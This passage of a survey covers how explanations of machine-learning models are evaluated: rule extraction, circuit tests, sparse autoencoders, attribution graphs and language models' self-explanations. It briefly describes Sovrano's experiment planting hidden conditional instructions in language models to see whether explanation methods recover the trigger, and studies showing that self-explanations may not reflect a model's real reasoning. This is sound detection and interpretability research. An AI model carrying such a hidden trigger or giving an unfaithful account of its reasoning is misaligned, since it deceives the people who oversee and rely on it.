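Suppose all sixteen types of loan applicant are equally common and the bank refuses anyone who scores 7 or more. The first leaf is labelled "approve", which is wrong for 5 of the 16. The best question is whether the applicant has both a low income and a missed payment, written 2-of-{low income, missed payment}. The bank refuses all four types that have both and approves 11 of the other twelve, or 92%. This is below 95%, so Trepan adds a second question, 3-of-{low income, short history, recent move}, which isolates the last refusal. The result is the exact rule set with five conditions.

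On real data, the trees were small and agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases.

| Task | Fidelity | Questions in the tree | Network's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
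| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

### Merging local rules

Other methods start with local rules that each explain one case and combine them into a global set. *GLocalX* (2021) assumes that similar cases have similar explanations. In Setzu's (2022) pseudocode, it sorts the local rule sets into a queue, then repeatedly merges two of them with reference to the black-box model until only one is left. The merging takes into account both fidelity and rule complexity.

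For example, the local rules for two refused applicants might be "low income, missed payment and short history" and "low income, missed payment and recent move". Merging them into "low income and missed payment" removes conditions without wrongly refusing anyone. Shortening the rule again, to "low income", would remove one more condition but wrongly refuse three applicants.

In a preliminary experiment with a random forest, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reduced about 600 local rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity.

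### Why rules are easy to measure

Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024) point out in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* that there is no generally accepted way to check whether importance scores are correct. For a rule, however, we can use one set of test cases to measure both how often it agrees with the model and how many cases it covers, and we can see its length by reading it.

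A very specific rule may apply to too few test cases for anyone to check it properly. Evaluators also have to measure how many cases the rules cover, even though *Interpretability Is Not Explainability* (Porcedda, 2023) treats a classifier's rules as a maximally complete explanation by definition.

Rules can also overlap and give conflicting predictions, so the evaluator needs a way to combine them. Alkhatib and colleagues use naive Bayes, a probability calculation that weighs all the applicable rules. The fidelity score then measures the rules and this calculation together, so a person who reads only the rules may predict the model's output less accurately.

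### Five extractors on fifteen datasets

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, compared Trepan with four other rule extractors. They trained neural networks with two hidden layers on 15 public datasets of 12,330 to 581,012 cases each, then applied all five extractors to every network.

Their eight metrics include fidelity, the number of rules, the average number of conditions per rule, and completeness, which is the share of cases that the rules cover. Vilone and Longo credit this definition to Cui and colleagues. The other four are accuracy, robustness to small changes in the input, the share of classes that the rules predict, and the overlap between rules. The table summarises their results on the three criteria, with averages and medians calculated from their figures for each dataset.

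| Method | Average fidelity | Average coverage | Median number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2,885 |
| Trepan | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3 |
| RxREN | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1 |
| RxNCM | 0.41 | 0.95 | 2 |
| REFNE | 0.39 | 0.59 | 8,467 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets, but its rule sets ranged from 397 to 150,534 rules, too many to read easily. Trepan never produced more than nine rules. On a bank marketing dataset, its two single-condition rules matched the network's predictions in 97% of cases, but on a dataset for recognising 26 letters, its four rules matched only 15%. Vilone and Longo had limited the size of Trepan's trees to save computing time, so a larger tree might have done better.

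REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule, which keeps each rule short but leaves many cases uncovered. On the letters it produced 538 rules that together covered 0.15% of the cases.

Vilone and Longo used the Friedman test to look for an overall winner. The test ranks the methods on each metric and checks whether any method ranks consistently higher or lower than the others. Only one of the 15 datasets, on credit-card defaults, gave a p-value below 0.05 (0.033), and REFNE appeared to be the worst method there. With 15 separate tests, there is about an even chance of at least one such result even if the methods don't differ. Vilone and Longo also report a pooled test over all the datasets, but its statistic of −1,414 is impossible because a Friedman statistic can't be negative.

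They conclude that no method is always superior. This is reasonable, but their test was unlikely to find a winner anyway because it gives every metric equal weight, so a method that ranks first on fidelity and last on size ends up near the middle. C4.5Rule-PANE ranked first on fidelity every time.

On the credit-card data, extra rules added little agreement with the network. RxREN's single rule, which names only one of the two possible outcomes, agreed with the network on 92.5% of clients, while C4.5Rule-PANE needed 2,885 rules to reach 94.2%. The single rule scores so well because the network gives nearly every client the same answer.

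### CEGA, Anchors and GLocalX

Alkhatib and colleagues propose CEGA, a method that looks for features that often occur together in local explanations. Its rules are "characteristic", meaning they go from the class to the conditions ("if the applicant is a bad risk, then ..."), rather than from the conditions to the class as discriminative rules do.

The experiment compared CEGA with GLocalX and with the unmerged rules from Anchors on 20 datasets with two classes each. The models were boosted trees, and both CEGA and GLocalX started from local rules produced by Anchors. Fidelity here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 if the rules perfectly separate the model's two predicted classes. The first three columns of figures are for one dataset, German Credit, and the last two are average ranks over all 20, where 1 is best.

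| Method | Fidelity (AUC) | Rules | Coverage | Average rank, fidelity | Average rank, number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.75 | 39 | 100% | 1.55 | 2.95 |
| GLocalX | 0.59 | 25 | 43% | 2.78 | 1.60 |
| CEGA | 0.79 | 6 | 100% | 1.68 | 1.45 |

Anchors and CEGA had significantly higher fidelity than GLocalX, and CEGA and GLocalX produced significantly fewer rules than Anchors. CEGA therefore offered the best combination of fidelity and number of rules in this experiment.

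The rules are few, but they are harder to interpret than their number suggests. One version of CEGA's rules for German Credit links bad risks to "purpose = education" with a confidence of 0.993 and to "purpose = new car" with 0.987. A loan has only one purpose, so these values can't be the shares of bad applicants who borrowed for each purpose. CEGA computes confidence from lists of features built from the local explanations, which can include features the applicant doesn't have. A loan officer who read the first rule in the ordinary way would conclude that nearly every bad risk had borrowed for education.

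Alkhatib and colleagues also ran CEGA with discriminative rules and found lower fidelity and more rules than with characteristic ones. But they tuned the confidence threshold for the characteristic rules and fixed it at 100% for the discriminative ones, so the difference may not be due to the rule format alone. They did not test either format on readers.

### Newer comparisons and the state of the verdict

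Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) tested their rule extractor, CFIRE, against CEGA and Anchors on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each. CFIRE finds sets of features that are often important together, draws boxes around the cases where each set is important, and keeps a small selection of boxes that covers the data. It left at least one class without usable rules for 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors did so for 564 when limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, and for 65 with no limit. On a home-equity credit dataset, CFIRE's 14 rules had an F1-score (a measure that combines precision and coverage) of 0.86 for agreement with the network, compared with 0.89 for 68 rules from the unlimited version of Anchors.

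CEGA did far worse here than in tests by its developers, Alkhatib and colleagues. Its F1-score was 0.29 instead of 0.90 for a spam dataset, and 0.09 instead of 0.86 for a blood-donation dataset. The two teams explained different kinds of model and used different settings, so neither result is necessarily wrong. But each team found its own method best, and the size of the gap shows how much a ranking of rule extractors can depend on the set-up.

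All of these experiments compare rule extractors with one another, so they can't show that rules are better than attributions. Sovrano (2025) compares the two more directly in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*. He gave five language models hidden instructions, such as to answer in one sentence unless the topic is very common, and tested whether explanation methods could recover the conditions that triggered the behaviour.

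RuleFit, an established rule extractor, ranked the exact condition first in 31% of cases. RuleSHAP, Sovrano's modification, ranked it first in 57%, using SHAP values to decide which features and rules to favour. SHAP alone scored 0.42 on the GPT models and 0.33 on the Llama models for putting a relevant feature first. SHAP's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the rule extractors, because a rule has to match the whole condition and SHAP only has to rank the features. The results still suggest that the 2019 verdict's choice between the two approaches is unnecessary, since combining them worked best.

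Rule extraction is still promising because some methods produce short, faithful rules with high coverage for some tabular data, and an evaluator can check all three properties. The evidence doesn't show that it is the most advanced kind of explanation, since no extractor does well everywhere and none of these comparisons measured whether people understand rules better than attributions.

### Large rule sets, images and text

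The readability of a rule set depends on the format of its rules as well as the number of features, which critics often blame for making rule sets unreadable. If a bank refuses applicants who have at least ten of twenty warning signs, an exact set of ordinary if-then rules needs 184,756 rules, one for each combination of ten signs. Trepan could express the same policy as a single 10-of-20 test.

Vilone and Longo's results also show that the number of features is a poor guide to the number of rules. C4.5Rule-PANE produced 91,562 rules for a physical-activity dataset with four features, but 7,115 for a board-game dataset with 42. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that describing some networks with high fidelity may require very large trees. More features take more computing time. With about 1,000 inputs, Anchors took 397 seconds on a dataset with nine features and 7,504 seconds on one with 57.

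Images and text are harder to explain with rules. A rule about the brightness of individual pixels would be useless to most readers even if it were exact, and Vilone and Longo used only datasets with features that people had designed by hand. The usual solution is to convert the input into meaningful features first. Sovrano did this by having each language model rate topics from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, such as how common or controversial they are. The resulting rules describe how the model's behaviour depends on these ratings, so they will miss anything in the text that the ratings don't capture. RuleSHAP also extracted many rules, between 943 and 2,316 per model.

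### Agreement without the same reasoning

Rules can give the same answers as the model for different reasons, as the substitute formula that ignored missed payments did in the bank's data. In Sovrano's experiment, the top-ranked rules from RuleFit and RuleSHAP were almost equally good at identifying the cases in which the hidden instruction applied, with median correlations of 0.75 and 0.76. But RuleSHAP found the exact condition nearly twice as often, a difference that an evaluator who looked only at agreement would have missed.

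Müller and colleagues describe a network that predicts whether people donate blood. CFIRE produced two rule sets for the same network from different local explanations. One predicts a donation if the person last gave blood recently and has given a fairly large amount in total. The other uses only the total amount, with a much higher threshold. Their F1-scores were 0.899 and 0.895, so there is almost no reason to prefer either account of what the network does on the basis of fidelity.

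Querying the model on unusual cases can rule out some false accounts of how it works. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, so its queries would also include applicants with a missed payment and no recent move, for whom the bank's original and substitute formulas give different scores. But these cases are unlike the training data, and two rule sets could still agree on every query while the network computes its answer in a third way.

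High fidelity can be enough for a reader who only wants to predict the model's decisions. A loan officer who needs to know which applicants the model will refuse can use any rule set that reliably identifies them. An engineer who wants to repair the model also needs to know how it works, which a high-fidelity rule set may not show.

### Replacing the model with its rules

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that if a surrogate matched a model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An imperfect surrogate misrepresents some of the model's decisions, which limits how far anyone can trust the surrogate. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using a model that people can understand without a surrogate.

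The loan model illustrates her point. If the bank uses the score only to approve or refuse applicants, it could use the exact five-condition rule set instead and would no longer need a separate explanation.

If the surrogate is imperfect, the bank has to consider its accuracy as well as its fidelity. Craven and Shavlik's trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks they imitated, but more accurate than ordinary decision trees trained directly on the data. These results support replacing the network with an extracted tree in some cases, but still training the network first. Newer methods for training readable models directly may have reduced the extracted trees' advantage.

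Rudin's dilemma also assumes that the surrogate has to account for every decision. An applicant covered by a rule such as "low income and a missed payment" can rely on it completely, even though that single rule can't replace the model.

Finally, the person who needs the explanation often cannot replace the model. A refused applicant or an outside auditor has to deal with the one the bank uses. An imperfect rule set with a known error rate can still be useful to them if they can check it against the model's decision in the case at hand.

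## Language-model explanations judged by the three criteria

A language model reads free text, which has no short list of features for a rule or an attribution to name. Researchers therefore often identify the parts of the network that carry out a task, or ask the model to explain its answer in words. Both kinds of explanation need new tests. An evaluator tests an account of the network's parts by switching components off instead of removing input features. To test a written explanation, the evaluator first has to work out what it implies about the model's behaviour.

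### Three tests for a circuit

A circuit is a set of a network's components that together carry out a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right word is "Mary".

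The model gives each possible next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. According to the paper, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

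To run the circuit alone, they replace the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) that of the circuit C alone. The three tests are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of components in the circuit.
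- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is a set K of other circuit components for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

The set K matters when different components can do the same job. Suppose the bank's network has two parts, A and B, that both detect a missed payment, and the network adds 3 points if at least one of them detects it. A circuit with only A is faithful, because it also adds 3 points. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit adds nothing and the network still adds 3, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both parts is complete. Removing only A from it has no effect, but removing A after B lowers the result from 3 to 0. The same is true of removing B after A, so both parts pass the minimality test.

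Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, keeping 87% of the performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit was weakest on completeness. It did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but when they searched for the worst sets, the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference.

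The faithfulness test measures a form of sufficiency by keeping only the named parts and checking the output. The completeness test covers both completeness and correlation, since it checks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses and whether it can be used to predict correctly how further damage affects the model. Minimality falls under complexity, but it only rules out unnecessary parts. A circuit with a thousand necessary components would pass even though nobody could follow it, so the evaluator should also report the circuit's size.

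A high faithfulness score alone can be misleading. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out two groups of heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they proposed. One missing group makes the right answer less likely, and the other is a set of backup heads that copy the name only if the usual heads fail. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the usual name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The simpler circuit did clearly worse on completeness with random sets, though the search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

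Such backups are hard to find by switching off one component at a time, because the output hardly changes. The opposite experiment starts from an altered input and restores one component at a time to its original state. It would find A and B in the bank's network but miss two components that have an effect only together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two experiments to find both kinds of component and tell them apart.

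Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a mistake. If the model detects the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence that did this, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is useful evidence of correlation because it doesn't depend on the method used to switch off components, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

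### How the method of switching off changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the same circuit gets very different scores depending on how the experiment is set up. The evaluator has to choose how finely to divide the network, whether to switch off components or the connections between them, what value to put in their place, and at which positions in the text. Other choices are whether to destroy or restore information, and whether to do so inside or outside the circuit. No two of the seven earlier studies the paper compares made the same choices.

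For the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, other reasonable ways of measuring the score moved it from 87% to above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Switching off connections instead of whole heads gave a median well over 100%, even though Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections.

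The score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25/2.55, or 88%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 80% and 500%, gives 290%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores and that a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

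These results bear on the earlier dispute over whether faithfulness measures all capture one quantity or are tests of different claims. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model built from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carried only information about each word's position, which is the same for every input. Setting its signal to zero destroys this information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. The connection can be left out if its signal is instead replaced with one from another input, because the position information is preserved. Both answers are correct, but for different definitions of the task. Similarly, a circuit for choosing between two names can omit the parts that determine that a name should come next.

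Different claims can't explain the variation between sentences, because Miller and colleagues also found this variation when they held the method fixed. A circuit that scores 174% on half the sentences and 0% on the other half averages 87% without describing the model well on any of them. The evaluator should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

Circuits can also depend on the wording of the sentences used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used several variants of the sentences for the same naming task to search GPT-2 for circuits containing 5% of the model's connections. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences, while a circuit found on a variant with filler scored 0.33 on them. If the first search had captured how the model handles two-person sentences, its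 circuit should have scored higher on them than the other circuit.

### Scoring circuits across sizes

A larger circuit will usually be more faithful, and the whole network is perfectly faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, therefore test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. At each size they calculate

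f = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component switched off. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so it increases when a circuit does either better or worse than the full model. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does. CMD is therefore closer to the criterion of correlation.

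The table gives the CMD for the naming task and for a set of difficult school science questions. Lower values are better. The first three methods use gradients to estimate the importance of each connection ("edge") or component ("node").

| Method | GPT-2, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
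| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The edge-based methods are far better than random and almost perfect on names. However, a CMD of 0.03 is weaker evidence of a small, faithful circuit than it looks. The area weights each range of circuit sizes by its width, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the total. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the connections and everything with 5% or more would also have a CMD of about 0.03. A reader who needs a circuit small enough to understand should look at the left end of the curve instead of the total.

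Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Testing every connection exactly, one at a time, scored 0.28, below the random ranking's 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method may have scored poorly because it used fewer examples, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict what happens when several change together.

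*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. The size of the circuit needed for a task also depends on how much of the output the circuit has to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a network, mostly in its early layers, can reconstruct the model's probabilities for the most likely next words.

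These scores measure whether a method has found the right components of a circuit, but to understand the circuit, a person still has to work out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks test only the search for components, and proposes one that tests explanations of what those components do.

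### Sparse autoencoders

A single component of a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a circuit of whole components hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

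where the penalty increases with feature activity. A larger λ gives the reader fewer features to examine for each word but leaves more of the original signal out.

Neither half of this total tests whether the model uses the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Korznikov and colleagues with autoencoders whose features barely changed from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

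Mueller and colleagues tested sparse-autoencoder features more directly. They proposed a simple algorithm for a task, copied the internal values for one of its steps from one input to another, and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicts. For the step that holds the answer to a science question in Gemma-2, selected ordinary neurons gave the predicted result 82% of the time on average, compared with 70% for autoencoder features and 88% for directions trained for that step. For carrying the one in addition, neurons and autoencoder features were about equal, at 33% and 32%. These autoencoders made the signals sparser but did not make the steps easier to locate.

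### Attribution graphs and what they leave unexplained

An attribution graph traces how the words of one prompt lead to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, approximates what some of the model's layers compute, using features that may be easier to interpret. When it replaced those layers in a small 18-layer model, the most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

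To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error node wherever the transcoder's result differs from the model's. The graph then reproduces the output exactly, so agreement on this output says nothing about the quality of the explanation. The useful question is how much of the work the error nodes do. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines in plain terms:

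- Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or words of the prompt, averaged over nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more.
- Replacement is the share of the paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features.

For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is the average of the two non-error shares, weighted by 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, which is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8 = 0.78. Completeness is higher because it counts the parts of a path that the features explain, even when the path starts at an error node.

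On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores aren't evidence that its transcoders are better than those of Ameisen and colleagues.

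A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts and count them as errors. For one prompt, this gives a trade-off curve between completeness and complexity.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A completeness of 0.80 means that the remaining 0.20 is influence from error nodes, for which the graph gives no cause, not that the graph explains 80% of the model's answers. This unexplained influence may be harmless if it is spread thinly, but it can also hide the step that matters. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but the graph could not show how it had recognised the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

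The scores also don't account for the method's assumptions. The graphs treat the model's attention patterns, which determine where each head gets its information, as fixed. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by picking B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for the letter B but doesn't show how the model determined that B was right. The missing step isn't an error node, so it doesn't lower either score. A feature also counts as explained once it is in the graph, even if nobody can say what it represents.

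Testing correlation requires changing features in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from exact. They also compared whole patterns of change in the real model with those in the version represented by the graphs. The patterns were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

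The cross-layer transcoder makes graphs simpler in a way that may lower their correlation with the model. For an analogy between capital cities and their countries, the average path in its graph had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. The separate transcoders showed a path of length seven made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the model works if the model builds up the signal in stages.

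### Whether a self-explanation mentions what mattered

A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. An evaluator can test it by changing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions what affected the answer.

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) proposed a test that inserts a word into the input. If the word changes the model's answer, the model's new explanation should mention it. But a model can pass by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The test also leaves out any insertion that doesn't change the answer, even if it greatly changes the answer's probability. A word that raises the probability of refusing a loan from 49% to 51% counts as important, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

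Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, address both problems with the correlational counterfactual test (CCT). They measure a word's impact as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers:

impact = ½ Σ | P(answer before) − P(answer after) |

CCT = corr over insertions of [ impact , mention ]

The loan examples have impacts of 0.02 and 0.48. Mention is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 otherwise, and corr is the Pearson correlation. In one case, the model had to judge whether a description of four horses pulling a carriage supported the statement that the horses were scrawny. Adding "joyous" to the description had an impact of 0.7, and the model's explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny.

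Suppose four insertions have impacts of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two, the CCT is 0.96. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.19. If they mention all four, the correlation is undefined because the mentions don't vary.

Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), answering common-sense questions (ECQA), and finding which of two sentences violates common sense (ComVE). In the results below, the models answered first and explained afterwards.

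| Task | Older test, 70B model: decisive words not mentioned | CCT, 7B model | CCT, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.245 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.040 | 0.172 |

Explanations for ECQA score best on the older test, but the 70B model's explanations for ECQA score worst on the CCT. Explanations for this dataset repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. The older test measures only completeness, while the CCT also penalises irrelevant content, so an explanation can't improve its CCT score just by being longer.

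The larger model did better on all three tasks, but even 0.411 is a modest correlation. Like faithfulness correlation, the CCT doesn't depend on scale, so it can be high even if every insertion has a tiny impact. Siegel and colleagues inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, didn't count synonyms as mentions, and didn't check whether the explanation made sense. They also showed the model 20 examples with human-written explanations, and warn that the length and style of such examples may affect the results as much as the model does.

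*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) extends this work to 75 models. It proposes a measure that accounts for the choice between concise and comprehensive explanations and does not depend on how many of the insertions matter. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whole concepts instead of single words. It changes a concept in the question, measures the effect on the answer, and compares that effect with how often the explanations imply that the concept made a difference.

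### Whether a reader can predict the next answer

An explanation can mention the right word and still not be useful. A model might explain a refusal by saying "the missed payment mattered" without saying whether it counted for or against the applicant. In a more demanding test, a person or another language model reads the explanation and predicts how the model would answer a related question. Researchers call this simulatability.

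The evaluator has to measure how much an explanation improves readers' predictions of the model's answers. If readers predict 80% of the answers correctly with the explanation and 78% without it, the explanation has hardly helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests for this improvement in two phases, with both people and language models as readers.

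The choice of new question matters as much as the choice of perturbation in a removal test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) pairs each of 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages with another, randomly chosen question about the same passage. An accurate explanation of the first answer may be irrelevant to the second question, so a low score would not show that the explanation is false. The explanation is more likely to be relevant if the second question changes only one fact, but the test then covers less of the model's behaviour.

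Simulatability combines the three criteria. A false explanation leads the reader to wrong predictions, an incomplete one makes the reader guess, and one that is too complex may confuse a human reader. A low score doesn't show which of these problems an explanation has. Another language model is a poor substitute for a person in judging complexity, since it can process a very long explanation that would tire a person.

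### How informative self-explanations are now

Early results were mostly discouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then gave them the edited text to see whether it did. Llama 2 and Mistral models were consistently faithful only when judging whether film reviews were positive, and Falcon models never did well.

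*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its test, one model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model uses the explanation to predict the first one's answer to a related question. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested. The paper reports that part of this gain comes from the models' knowledge of themselves, and not only from sensible reasons that an outside observer could also have supplied.

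*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit inputs to change their own answers, as in the 2024 experiments. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits increasingly targeted the evidence that people consider important. When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, the edits became smaller and closer to human judgement, but they changed the answer less often. These explanations were simpler and more plausible but correlated less with the model's behaviour, so an evaluator who judged them by length and appearance would have chosen the worse prompt.

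The recent results are strong evidence that self-explanations carry some information. They don't show that any particular explanation is true, because average prediction accuracy can improve even when many of the explanations are false. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* recommends treating self-explanations as evidence about behaviour, not as direct access to the model's reasoning.

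Developers can also train models to explain themselves better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edits prompts, records how a model's behaviour changes, and trains the model to predict those changes. Two models trained this way also became substantially better at the different task of predicting whether a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer.

A model trained on records of its own behaviour might only memorise how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests for this by training a model on correct explanations of its original behaviour. The training also changes the model's behaviour somewhat, so the evaluator can check whether its new explanations fit the old behaviour or the new. The paper reports that they fit the new behaviour, even though the training examples describe only the original model.

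This is good evidence that the explanations are linked to the model's current behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model produces them. *Would this change your answer?* explicitly makes no claim that its models introspect. A model could predict its own answers by learning general patterns in how prompts affect them. Such predictions are enough for a reader who wants to know what the model will do next, but an engineer who wants to know which components produced an answer still has to test the network.

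## Planning and reporting an evaluation of credit-denial explanations

A US creditor that refuses someone credit must give the applicant its principal reasons or explain the right to ask for them. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it.

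The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, covers all three criteria. It requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored (correlation) and to include every factor that was a principal reason (completeness). The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant (complexity).

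The advice about four reasons is weaker than the other two requirements, so a creditor with five principal reasons should list all five. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, suggest that a layperson using a decision-support system might accept a less faithful explanation if it is more compact, but a creditor can't make that choice for an applicant.

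The rules don't require the creditor to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. But telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

In 2022 the CFPB clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew this clarification in 2025, along with much other guidance. A 2026 rule then removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its effects. Shanklin and colleagues report that neither change affected the statute's notice requirement or the parts of the official interpretation quoted here. Creditors therefore have the same duty as before, but less guidance on how to meet it when the model is a black box.

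### How the Wells Fargo procedure selects reasons

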